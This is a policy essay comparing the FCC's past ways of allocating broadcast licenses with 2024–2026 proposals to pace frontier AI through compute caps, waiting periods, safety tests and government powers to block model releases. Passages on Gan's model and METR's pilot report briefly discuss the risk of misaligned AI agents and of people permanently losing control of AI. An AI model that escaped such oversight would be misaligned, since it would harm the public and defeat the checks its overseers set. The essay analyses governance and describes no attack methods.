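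Obligations work well for things an inspector can measure. Many regulators require mobile companies to cover a certain area or share of the population by a set date. The FCC has also limited how much spectrum one company could hold in a market, which makes it harder for a large carrier to buy licenses just to keep them from rivals.

Coverage requirements may also offset a side effect of the auctions. Bauer argues that a company that has borrowed heavily to buy a license may charge more and build more slowly, and finds "qualified support" for this in international data. Fees for third-generation mobile licenses ranged from nothing in Finland to almost $1,948 per subscriber in Germany. Other economists reply that the fee is a sunk cost, so a company will charge and build whatever is most profitable from then on. Kwerel found that cellular prices did not rise after licenses changed hands, which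 supports them on prices, but the C block bankruptcies show that debt can delay the building of a network.

An obligation that nobody can check may make the auction's result worse. If the regulator in the example cannot measure harm, the first company can ignore the limit and bid $100 million again. A third company with the same earnings and the same $30 million cost of complying, but which intends to keep its word, can bid only $70 million and loses to the company that plans to cheat. A large deposit, forfeited for any violation, would discourage cheating only if the regulator had a fair chance of proving a violation.

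## 1991 to 2026: selection on merit after the hearings

The three A and B block licenses that the FCC awarded outside the auction came from its pioneer's preference program. The program began in 1991, when the FCC still assigned licenses by hearing or lottery, and lasted six years. The FCC still compares applicants for noncommercial stations, but now does so by adding up points. It also still decides whether a broadcaster serves the public well enough to renew or sell a license.

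### Licenses for inventors

When the FCC awarded licenses by lottery, a company with an idea for a new mobile service had to disclose its plans to persuade the agency to set aside frequencies, and could then lose the drawing to applicants who had invented nothing. The FCC's *New Personal Communications Services; Pioneer's Preference Review* (1994) describes the pioneer's preference program as a way to reduce that risk. A pioneer would get a license without facing competing applications.

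Under the test set out in *Freeman Engineering Associates, Inc. v. F.C.C.* (Sentelle, 1997), an applicant had to show that it had developed a new service or technology, or made an existing one more advanced, and that the idea was feasible. The FCC's final rules for the service also had to be a reasonable outgrowth of the applicant's proposal. In principle every company that passed could have a license, so success depended more on meeting a standard of novelty than on beating other applicants.

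The FCC received 96 requests in its proceeding on new mobile services and dismissed 39 because they left out required information. In December 1993 it chose three winners for the broadband licenses, according to the FCC's *Establishment of New Personal Communications Services* (1994). American Personal Communications (APC) had worked out how new mobile systems could share frequencies with the microwave links already using them. Cox had connected wireless telephones through a cable television network. Omnipoint had built the first practical equipment for the new band.

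Each winner had to build a system that substantially used its invention, and had to keep the license for three years or until it met its five-year construction target, whichever came first.

In May 1994, Dingell told the FCC's general counsel, William Kennard, that his subcommittee was investigating allegations of private lobbying, weak testing and rewards worth far more than the inventions. Kennard's reply appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *FCC Pioneer Preference Policy* (1995). His office had questioned more than 120 current and former commissioners and staff members and found no violations of the ex parte rules. But it had contacted only people who worked or had worked at the agency, and some of those it questioned couldn't remember the details of their contacts.

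The rules also permitted a good deal of lobbying. Once someone formally opposed a company's request, the company could not argue its case in private. But it could still talk to commissioners about the general rules for the service, which helped determine whether its proposal qualified.

### The price of a prize

The FCC at first gave the three licenses away. It reasoned in December 1993 that charging the winners would be unfair because they had disclosed their designs under the old rules. But the winners' competitors were about to pay large sums at auction, and several losing companies sued. In August 1994 the FCC reversed its decision and set the price at 90 percent of what comparable licenses sold for. That December, Congress lowered the figure to 85 percent and barred further challenges to the three awards.

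The FCC's *Pioneers' Preference Payments for Initial Authorizations in the Broadband Personal Communications Service* (1996) compares what each pioneer owed with the auction price of the other license in the same region.

| Company | Region | Pioneer's price | Auction price of the other license | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | Washington–Baltimore | $102.3 million | $211.8 million | 52% |
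| Cox | Los Angeles–San Diego | $251.9 million | $493.5 million | 49% |
| Omnipoint | New York | $347.5 million | $442.7 million | 22% |

Together the three companies owed about $446 million less than their rivals had paid, a discount of 39 percent instead of the intended 15. The law based the price on the average bid in the other large markets, $15.48 per resident, while bidders had paid about $26 per resident in Los Angeles. The comparison may overstate the discount somewhat, because one license in each region was already taken and competition for the only one left probably raised its price.

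Another winner, Mtel, had earned a preference for a narrowband license. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Mobile Communications Corporation of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, Mtel too had expected to pay nothing, but Congress authorized auctions before Mtel received the license.

Auctions also weakened the case for the program, since an inventor who could convince investors could now bid for a license. The FCC's *Pioneer's Preference Rules* (1995) therefore required applicants to show that they could not earn an adequate return on an invention without a guaranteed license, and allowed outside experts to review their claims. Congress ended the program in August 1997. By then about 140 parties had applied and five had won preferences, according to the FCC's 1997 order closing the program.

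### Qualcomm and the meaning of "new"

Qualcomm was one of the losers. It had applied in May 1992, citing CDMA, a technique that lets many calls share a channel by giving each its own code. The FCC rejected CDMA as an adaptation of technology Qualcomm had already developed for existing cellular frequencies. But Omnipoint had also adapted earlier work from another band. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could refuse to reward adaptations but had to treat the two companies alike.

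The FCC asked for another round of comments. Congress ended the program while the matter was pending, and in September 1997 the agency dismissed Qualcomm's request, saying it no longer had the power to grant a preference. *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rogers, 1999) rejected that reasoning and ordered the FCC to give Qualcomm a preference "forthwith". The license Qualcomm wanted, for southern Florida, had gone to a Sprint company at auction. In June 2000, eight years after Qualcomm applied, the FCC instead gave it a voucher worth $125 million in any spectrum auction.

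When it announced the voucher, Qualcomm (2000) said that nearly 60 million people were using its technology, while the winning inventions of 1992 had seen "only limited deployment". Qualcomm was not impartial, but the record of at least one winner supports its claim. In RCR Wireless News' *Omnipoint-Qualcomm Pioneer's Preference Battle Builds*, Omnipoint acknowledged that it had no customers using its winning technology. It had installed the technology in base stations covering 36.94 percent of the New York region's population, just above the required one-third, and argued that this satisfied the FCC. This was hard to contradict because the FCC had never defined "substantial use". An official told the paper that the agency had hoped to "scare the pioneer into using it".

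Omnipoint blamed changes in the FCC's technical rules for making its handsets obsolete, and said the companies it hoped to sell to had chosen other systems. The FCC had also set out to reward novelty, and a novel product can fail commercially. The FCC's clearest error was applying a stricter definition of novelty to Qualcomm than to Omnipoint. Still, Qualcomm's CDMA spread around the world without a preference, so the reward does not seem to have been necessary in this case.

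### Points instead of opinions

By 1998 the FCC had also stopped holding hearings for noncommercial licenses, after its own review board called the noncommercial criteria "vague" and "meaningless". Applicants had to bargain with each other, and some filed hoping that a rival would pay them to withdraw. *FCC seeks a better way to choose noncommercial spectrum licensees* (Conciatore, 1998) reported a backlog of almost 800 conflicting applications in October 1998, when the FCC proposed choosing licensees by either a lottery or a point system.

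Todd Gray, a lawyer who represented about 300 public stations, disliked both lotteries and points and hoped the FCC would reconsider hearings. He called lotteries "nonsensical in this context". He thought the FCC could use points to establish that two applicants were both part of a community's cultural life, but not which was more so. Doug Vernier, who managed a public radio station in Iowa, thought anything would be better than the existing deadlock.

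By February 1999 most of the public broadcasters had settled on a point system. Conciatore (1999), in *Pubcasters endorse point systems for assigning reserved spectrum*, reported their argument that a lottery would abandon any attempt to serve the public interest. They also argued that it would reward whoever filed most often, meaning a few religious networks that were applying all over the country for stations fed by satellite. Two of those networks, Calvary Chapel and the Educational Media Foundation, suggested a lottery. Each side's position also served its own interests, since points for local roots would help local public stations and random draws would help chains.

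The FCC's *Reexamination of Comparative Standards for Noncommercial Educational Applicants* (2000) adopted a point system. The FCC first checks whether one proposal wins outright by bringing a first or second noncommercial service to enough people. If none does, it adds up points under rules that now work as follows.

| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Established local applicant | 3 | Being local continuously for at least two years before filing |
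| Local diversity of ownership | 2 | Having no interest in a station whose main coverage area overlaps the new one |
| Statewide network | 2 | Running certain educational networks; available only to applicants that do not claim the ownership points |
| Technical proposal | 1 or 2 | Reaching at least 10 percent (1 point) or 25 percent (2 points) more area and people than the next-best proposal |

If two applicants tie, the one with fewer existing stations and permits wins. If they are still tied, the one with fewer pending applications wins. After that, the FCC prefers an applicant that lost an earlier contest and still has no station. Applicants that remain tied must share the frequency.

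Suppose three applicants want the same channel. A college has been in town for decades but already owns a station there. A community group formed 18 months ago proposes a signal that would cover 12 percent more area and people than the college's. A national network owns 300 stations, none of them nearby.

| Applicant | Local | Ownership | Technical | Total | Existing stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
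| College | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Community group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| National network | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 300 |

The community group wins on the first tie-breaker. It would have lost to the college by three points to two if its signal had reached only 9 percent more people, and would have won by six to three if it had formed six months earlier. The network earns as many ownership points as a group with no stations, because the criterion counts only overlapping stations.

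These cutoffs are crude, but anyone can see why the winner won. The FCC in effect published the weights it had refused to state in 1965. It also protected the result better than it had protected integration, because for a winning station's first four years on the air, the owner can sell only to a buyer that would have earned at least as many points.

### The 2021 window

The FCC accepts noncommercial applications only during occasional filing windows. It opened one for full-power FM stations in November 2021. In May 2022 its staff resolved 13 groups of conflicting applications by the first-or-second-service test, and in August the FCC ruled on 27 more groups in a single order. Some contests ran into 2023, which is still quick compared with the hearings, although nobody seems to have published an average decision time for the point system.

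The process is fast partly because the FCC relies on what applicants certify. In 2010 the agency described it as a simplified "paper hearing" in which it generally awards the points an applicant claims. It leaves it largely to rivals to expose false certifications by petitioning against the winner. It also breaks ties using data that applicants supply. The score sheets have a notation for claims the agency rejects, so it corrects at least some of them.

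One such sheet, the FCC's *Noncommercial Educational Groups*, includes a contest in Soldotna, Alaska, in which the Educational Media Foundation scored zero points. The foundation had 719 existing authorizations, so it would lose a tie to almost any other applicant. A lottery of the kind the foundation suggested in 1999 would have given it a chance of winning.

Applicants can also arrange the facts in their favor. A chain could help set up a local group two years before a filing window and supply its programs later, much as investors once recruited nominal owners. This is harder to plan when windows are rare and unpredictable, and the evidence from 2021 doesn't show how often anyone tried.

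Before that window, the FCC (2020) stopped requiring applicants to write localism and diversity pledges into their governing documents to earn points. It also let applicants earn credit by giving up existing stations, and it expanded the tie-breakers so that fewer winners would have to share time.

### Low-power stations and a typing error

The FCC scores applicants for low-power FM stations, which usually reach only a few miles, on a separate scale of six criteria worth one point each. An applicant earns points for two years' presence in the community, for owning no other stations, and for being a tribe that will serve tribal land. It can earn the other three through pledges, with one point for promising at least eight hours of local programs a day, one for promising a local studio open to the public, and a third for promising both.

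The studio must have staff for at least 20 hours a week, which was also the minimum for integration credit. A promised studio is easier to verify than an owner's commitment to the job, because anyone can check whether the studio exists. Even so, a dispute over a studio pledge from the December 2023 filing window reached the commissioners in 2025.

Tied applicants that agree to share a frequency can also combine their points, so they have a reason to form coalitions. REC Networks' *73.872 Selection procedure for mutually exclusive LPFM applications* lists four sets of changes or clarifications to the selection rule since January 2000.

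Strict rules can disqualify an applicant for an honest mistake. Students at Athens State University in Alabama meant to apply for channel 250 but typed 210, where their station would have been too close to three others. The FCC's *Athens State University Application for a Construction Permit* (April 2026) upheld the dismissal. The rules did not allow applicants to correct this kind of error, the agency had warned them to check for typing mistakes, and it thought an exception would be unfair to those who had filed correctly.

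The university had no rival for the channel, so its mistake gave it no advantage. It argued that the town would lose its only FM station with a local studio and might wait another decade for a chance to apply. The FCC dismissed the application in little more than a month, but the appeals did not end until 867 days after the university filed, which was longer than the average hearing took. The agency had rejected three similar appeals the previous September.

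### Power over stations already on the air

After a broadcaster gets its license, the FCC must still find that each renewal and each sale serves the public interest. Blake predicted in 1994 that auctions would erode the idea of the public interest except in broadcasting, where Congress had written specific rules on matters such as indecency and children's programs. The main disputes of 2025 involved the general public interest standard rather than these rules.

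In July 2025 the FCC, under Chairman Brendan Carr, approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to Skydance. Earlier that month Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. To win approval, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

In September Carr criticized remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and suggested companies could take action against Kimmel themselves or the FCC would have more work to do. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval to buy another station group, said it would stop carrying the show. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back the following week.

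Carr defends himself by saying that broadcasters, unlike cable channels or podcasters, use public airwaves under licenses that carry duties. He also says local stations should feel free to drop national programs their viewers dislike. He told senators in December 2025 that the agency was "empowering broadcasters to meet their public interest obligations", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

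Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, likened the handling of the Paramount sale to extortion. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, praised Carr's energy, though he had earlier called the threat over Kimmel "dangerous as hell". Cruz said at the hearing that the public interest standard was no longer useful and that Congress should reform it.

The critics can show that the companies gave way while they needed something from the FCC, but not that they gave way because of it. Nexstar said it had made its decision without contacting the agency, and ABC also had angry affiliates to consider. Carr's threat is stronger evidence of pressure than the Paramount settlement because he made it in public.

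In January 2026 FCC staff warned television stations that talk show interviews might not qualify for the news exemption from the equal-time rule, which entitles rival candidates to comparable airtime. The warning rested on a specific law, but it too could make stations cautious before anyone had ruled against them.

A comparative hearing ended in a decision that the losers could challenge in court, but an official with continuing discretion over an existing station may get what he wants without issuing a decision. The FCC issued no order about Kimmel, so ABC had nothing to appeal. Richard Wiley's pressure on the networks in the 1970s escaped review for much the same reason.

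The FCC's power over a station does not depend on how the station got its license. An owner that bought its channel at auction needs the agency's permission to sell it, just as the winner of a hearing does. Sales also create more frequent opportunities for pressure than renewals, since most television licenses do not expire until 2028 or later. An agency could instead choose a licensee on merit and then do no more than enforce a few written conditions.

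Much depends on who is chairman when the standard is this broad. Cruz entered into the hearing record an April 2018 letter in which Cantwell and eleven other senators asked the FCC to investigate news broadcasts by Sinclair, a large owner of television stations. Ajit Pai, then the chairman, refused, saying that the First Amendment did not let the agency punish a station for the content of its news. Carr was already a commissioner, and the statute's public interest standard has not changed since.

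## 2024 to 2026: proposals and practice in tying AI compute to safety

Chips are easier to regulate than anything else that goes into an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large data centers are hard to hide, that officials can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that a few companies dominate key steps in making them. The paper was an early, detailed case for using compute to steer AI toward safer uses, although its nineteen authors disagreed about which of its example policies would be desirable.

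Officials could steer AI development by directing more compute to developers who are likely to use AI well and less to others. Sastry and colleagues call this a "blunt tool" because it depends on reliable advance information about who will do good or harm. The FCC needed the same kind of information about its license applicants.

The paper's most ambitious example is a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices, then resell or lease them at a pace they considered safe. The operator could refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted. But in the paper's illustration of how a reserve might slow AI down, the reserve treats all buyers alike. It fills half of every order and keeps the other half for at least six months, so officials would not have to decide which company was safer. However, a company that wanted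 50,000 chips would have a reason to order 100,000, since the reserve would pay for the half it kept.

### Computing time for researchers

Governments already award some compute on merit, but to researchers. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US pilot program led by the National Science Foundation, began in January 2024 and chose its first 35 projects that May. Britain's AI Research Resource offers time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, and EuroHPC, a European partnership, offers time on machines in several countries.

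Applicants typically explain what they want to study and how much computing time they need, and reviewers judge the quality of the research and whether the plan is feasible. EuroHPC sends large requests to outside scientists, whose review takes months, but approves small test allocations within weeks after a technical check.

This is a contest on merit, but less is at stake than in a broadcast hearing. Reviewers can give many applicants a share, and a rejected team can still rent chips commercially if it can afford them. The winners receive a subsidy, whereas a broadcast license permits its holder to do something the law forbids to everyone else.

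Reviewers also look mainly for scientific quality rather than safety. Sastry and colleagues expect most academic and nonprofit users to do socially useful work, but they want oversight of subsidized compute because poorly supervised grants in other fields have paid for unjustifiably risky research.

### Fixed limits for every company

By 2026 the debate over frontier companies had turned to "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. In July more than 1,300 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work.

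The AI Futures Project offered four options in August, and the first three would apply the same limit to every frontier company. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers.

Under the second, a company might have to reserve at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Safety research can also make models more capable, so auditors would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. The project would instead require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then gain little by using that share to improve its own models, because its rivals could read about the improvements.

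The third option limits which models a company may use to automate its own research. The project suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and give people more time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it works on its successor.

In November two of the project's researchers, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a simpler limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and the share that goes to capabilities research would then be capped. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to such research before the cap. In what they call a rough estimate, a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of AI progress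 driven by AI itself) by about a year.

Under a percentage limit, a regulator has no fixed total to divide. With a 15 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, and one with 200,000 could use 30,000. The smaller company could raise its allowance by buying more chips, without persuading an official that it deserved a larger one. Companies would still have reason to argue over what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to write.

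All such limits work only if auditors can see the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same is true of rules that do not mention compute, such as a ban on using new models for research.

### Who gives up the compute

A company that must do more safety research has to take compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. The paper models a single company that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but it must limit how much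 service customers lose and may delay any advance by no more than 12 months.

If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capabilities research, each advance arrives later. That leaves more time for safety research, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models at each stage, and customers wait longer for the research to end and its chips to become available. In the model, halving the share of compute in capabilities research slows it by only about 29 percent.

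The better source depends on how many of those chips can serve customers after the research ends. If all of them can, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent. Delay then has a large downside, so customers should provide the extra safety compute. If none can, the customers' share stays at 45 percent and capabilities research should contribute too. In Gan's main scenario the dividing line is 63.5 percent.

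That line depends on how the company divides its compute at the start. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that spending counts as capabilities research, research is the cheaper source of compute even when customers could use every chip it frees.

In the main scenario, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety mostly in the early months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. An initial risk of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The starting risks and the benefits of safety research are assumptions, so these figures do not predict what a law would achieve. But they give a reason to consider a safety minimum separately from a slowdown,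 since most of the benefit in this model comes without the slowdown.

### Thresholds and the power to block

Under a threshold rule, each company or model is assessed separately and may proceed if it meets a standard. In the AI Futures Project's fourth option, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would enforce a maximum, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. Companies could choose how to stay below it, for instance by using safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. The project's best guess was that this would be the ideal system, but it admitted that the system was "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" than the other options because judging risk is subjective.

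The 1 percent figure is an illustration, but it would be a loose limit. A company that stayed exactly at it for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 45 percent. Limiting each company's risk does not limit the total, and a government that capped the total would have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among companies.

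The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favors a conditional version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research would likely pose severe risks. If companies carried out research of those kinds, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff toward serving customers, developing new applications or making further research safer. Until then, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models. One of its criteria is that a measure should not create a regulatory apparatus that others are likely to misuse.

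Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed more direct control in June 2026, when it asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations if their developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the approach to federal safety testing of airplanes.

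Amodei (2026) went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The fifth principle was to pace the frontier as a whole.

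In September, Parekh had considered either limiting compute for capabilities research or blocking models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing them down. He thinks that this, combined with the testing requirement, would be close to a license to train.

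OpenAI published its own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that the essay did not propose a government enforcer. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

The waiting period is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and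 white-collar automation by about four. These are midpoints of very uncertain forecasts. In both cases, white-collar automation is delayed by more than the length of the wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new model.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more sharply over whether to use compute limits or thresholds. Lifland's colleague Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so approval would depend on unprincipled judgments and leave room for favoritism. Westover would start with fixed limits, such as a six-month wait before a company may use a new model for research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

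Amodei anticipated part of this objection. He wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary and secret judgments. A good process would help a company challenge an unfair decision, but it would not supply the missing standard. The FCC's hearings had elaborate procedures, but its criteria were still vague.

### No contest for a share

The proposals fall into a few types.

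| Proposal or program | Limit or test | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, options 1 to 3 | Pause; minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent; nine-month wait | Uniform rule |
| Larsen and Dean | 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Uniform rule |
| Gan | Safety share for the only company in the model | Uniform rule |
| Amodei, waiting period | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Uniform rule |
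| AI Futures Project, option 4 | Risk below, for example, 1 percent a month | Threshold |
| IFP | Shift of resources once research becomes too dangerous | Threshold |
| Anthropic's June framework; Amodei, power to block | Tests and risk assessments | Threshold |
| NAIRR and similar programs | Scientific merit | Comparison among researchers |

None of the proposals for frontier companies would base a company's share of compute on how its safety practices compare with its rivals', and no law appears to do so. The comparative hearing therefore has no direct counterpart in current AI policy.

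A threshold can still affect competition. If an agency approves one company's model in March and takes until June to approve a rival's, the first company gets a three-month lead, even if the agency never compared the two. That lead could matter more in AI than it did in broadcasting, because a company can use an approved model to build the next one.

### Releasing models in 2026

While companies and researchers debated what a law should require, the US government began to intervene in the release of particular models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks, and then to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased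 models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that the framework was to give the government access up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for a government power to block dangerous releases.

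On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system that is involuntary in practice, and Lawfare's analysis reaches a similar conclusion.

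The government had security concerns in both cases, and it is reasonable to worry about models with strong hacking abilities. But it had published no standard by which outsiders could judge its decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the real motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had insisted on some limits to military use of its models. The feud is real, but it is a less complete explanation given that the government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later.

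The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Companies may know more than the public, but outsiders cannot check whether the government applies the same test to each company.

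This approach has no uniform rule or published threshold. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes it as a series of interventions in individual companies' affairs without clear rules. Under such a system, officials can favor one company over another without explaining why, and a company that complies with an informal request may have no decision to appeal, as ABC found when the FCC's chairman criticized one of its hosts. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that affected companies get no due process and wants Congress to act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have negotiated a frontier AI safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026.

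In the meantime, the administration has also turned to voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

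### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading companies get regulation to serve their own interests. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken some steps alone. But a company that slows down by itself may fall behind. Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.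 Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is an obvious obstacle.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Karpf wants regulation, but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all led by the company that is currently winning. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. Their support could mean that rivals share his concern, or that the leading companies would all benefit from a slower race.

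Motives are hard to establish, as they were when broadcasters endorsed a public interest test in 1925, but it is easier to ask whom the proposed rules would help. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would spare small developers the cost of compliance. Amodei also opposes two things that an industry seeking protection would normally want. He says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

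The capability thresholds give critics a better argument, because the thresholds would favor companies that already have large safety teams and good relations with evaluators. Anthropic has invested heavily in both. A safety rule is supposed to favor companies that are good at safety, so this doesn't make the thresholds a bad idea. But regulators might come to treat the leading company's methods as the definition of safety, which would hurt a rival with a different but equally good approach.

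Fixed compute limits can protect incumbents too. One of Westover's suggestions is to hold spending on AI research to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. If each company's limit depended on its own past spending, the largest companies would keep their lead and a newcomer might be allowed to spend almost nothing.

Westover is more worried that auditors will approve dangerous models because they lack firm standards and face heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

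## Applying the record to a contest for compute judged on safety

Suppose a government capped frontier compute and held comparative hearings to give the safest companies the largest shares. The regulator would face most of the FCC's troubles, some in a worse form, but it would also have a few remedies the FCC lacked.

### Delay

The FCC estimated in 1998 that an ordinary broadcast hearing took three to five years or more. A proposed radio station changed little in that time, but AI models change far faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

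At this rate, time horizons would double ten times during a three-year hearing and grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) if the trend held. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, and a thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work. In 720 days, the average the FCC gave for its hearings, time horizons would still double six or seven times, growing by a factor of about 95.

The trend may not last, and a tight cap would slow it. But evidence about safety would be out of date long before anything grew a thousandfold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. A regulator that took two years to judge such a company would be ruling on models the company had already replaced.

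Judging safety doesn't have to be this slow. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the month ending on March 16 and came out in May. But the companies took part voluntarily, and none stood to lose compute over the result. A company that lost billions of dollars' worth of compute in a ranking would go to court, and appeals caused much of the delay in the FCC's longest cases.

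Someone would also have to decide who used the compute while an allocation was in dispute. RKO kept its Los Angeles channel through years of litigation because an incumbent's license stayed in force until the final decision. If AI companies likewise kept their old shares during a dispute, the company with the most to lose would have a strong reason to prolong it. If the new shares took effect at once, a company that won its appeal could not get back the months it had lost.

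### Criteria without weights

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei replied with a list of steps the company had taken for safety to its own disadvantage. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) goes through both. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending to speed up AI research and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei pointed to strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delayed model and support for a California safety law when such laws were unpopular. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, defended two and called the other four ordinary business.

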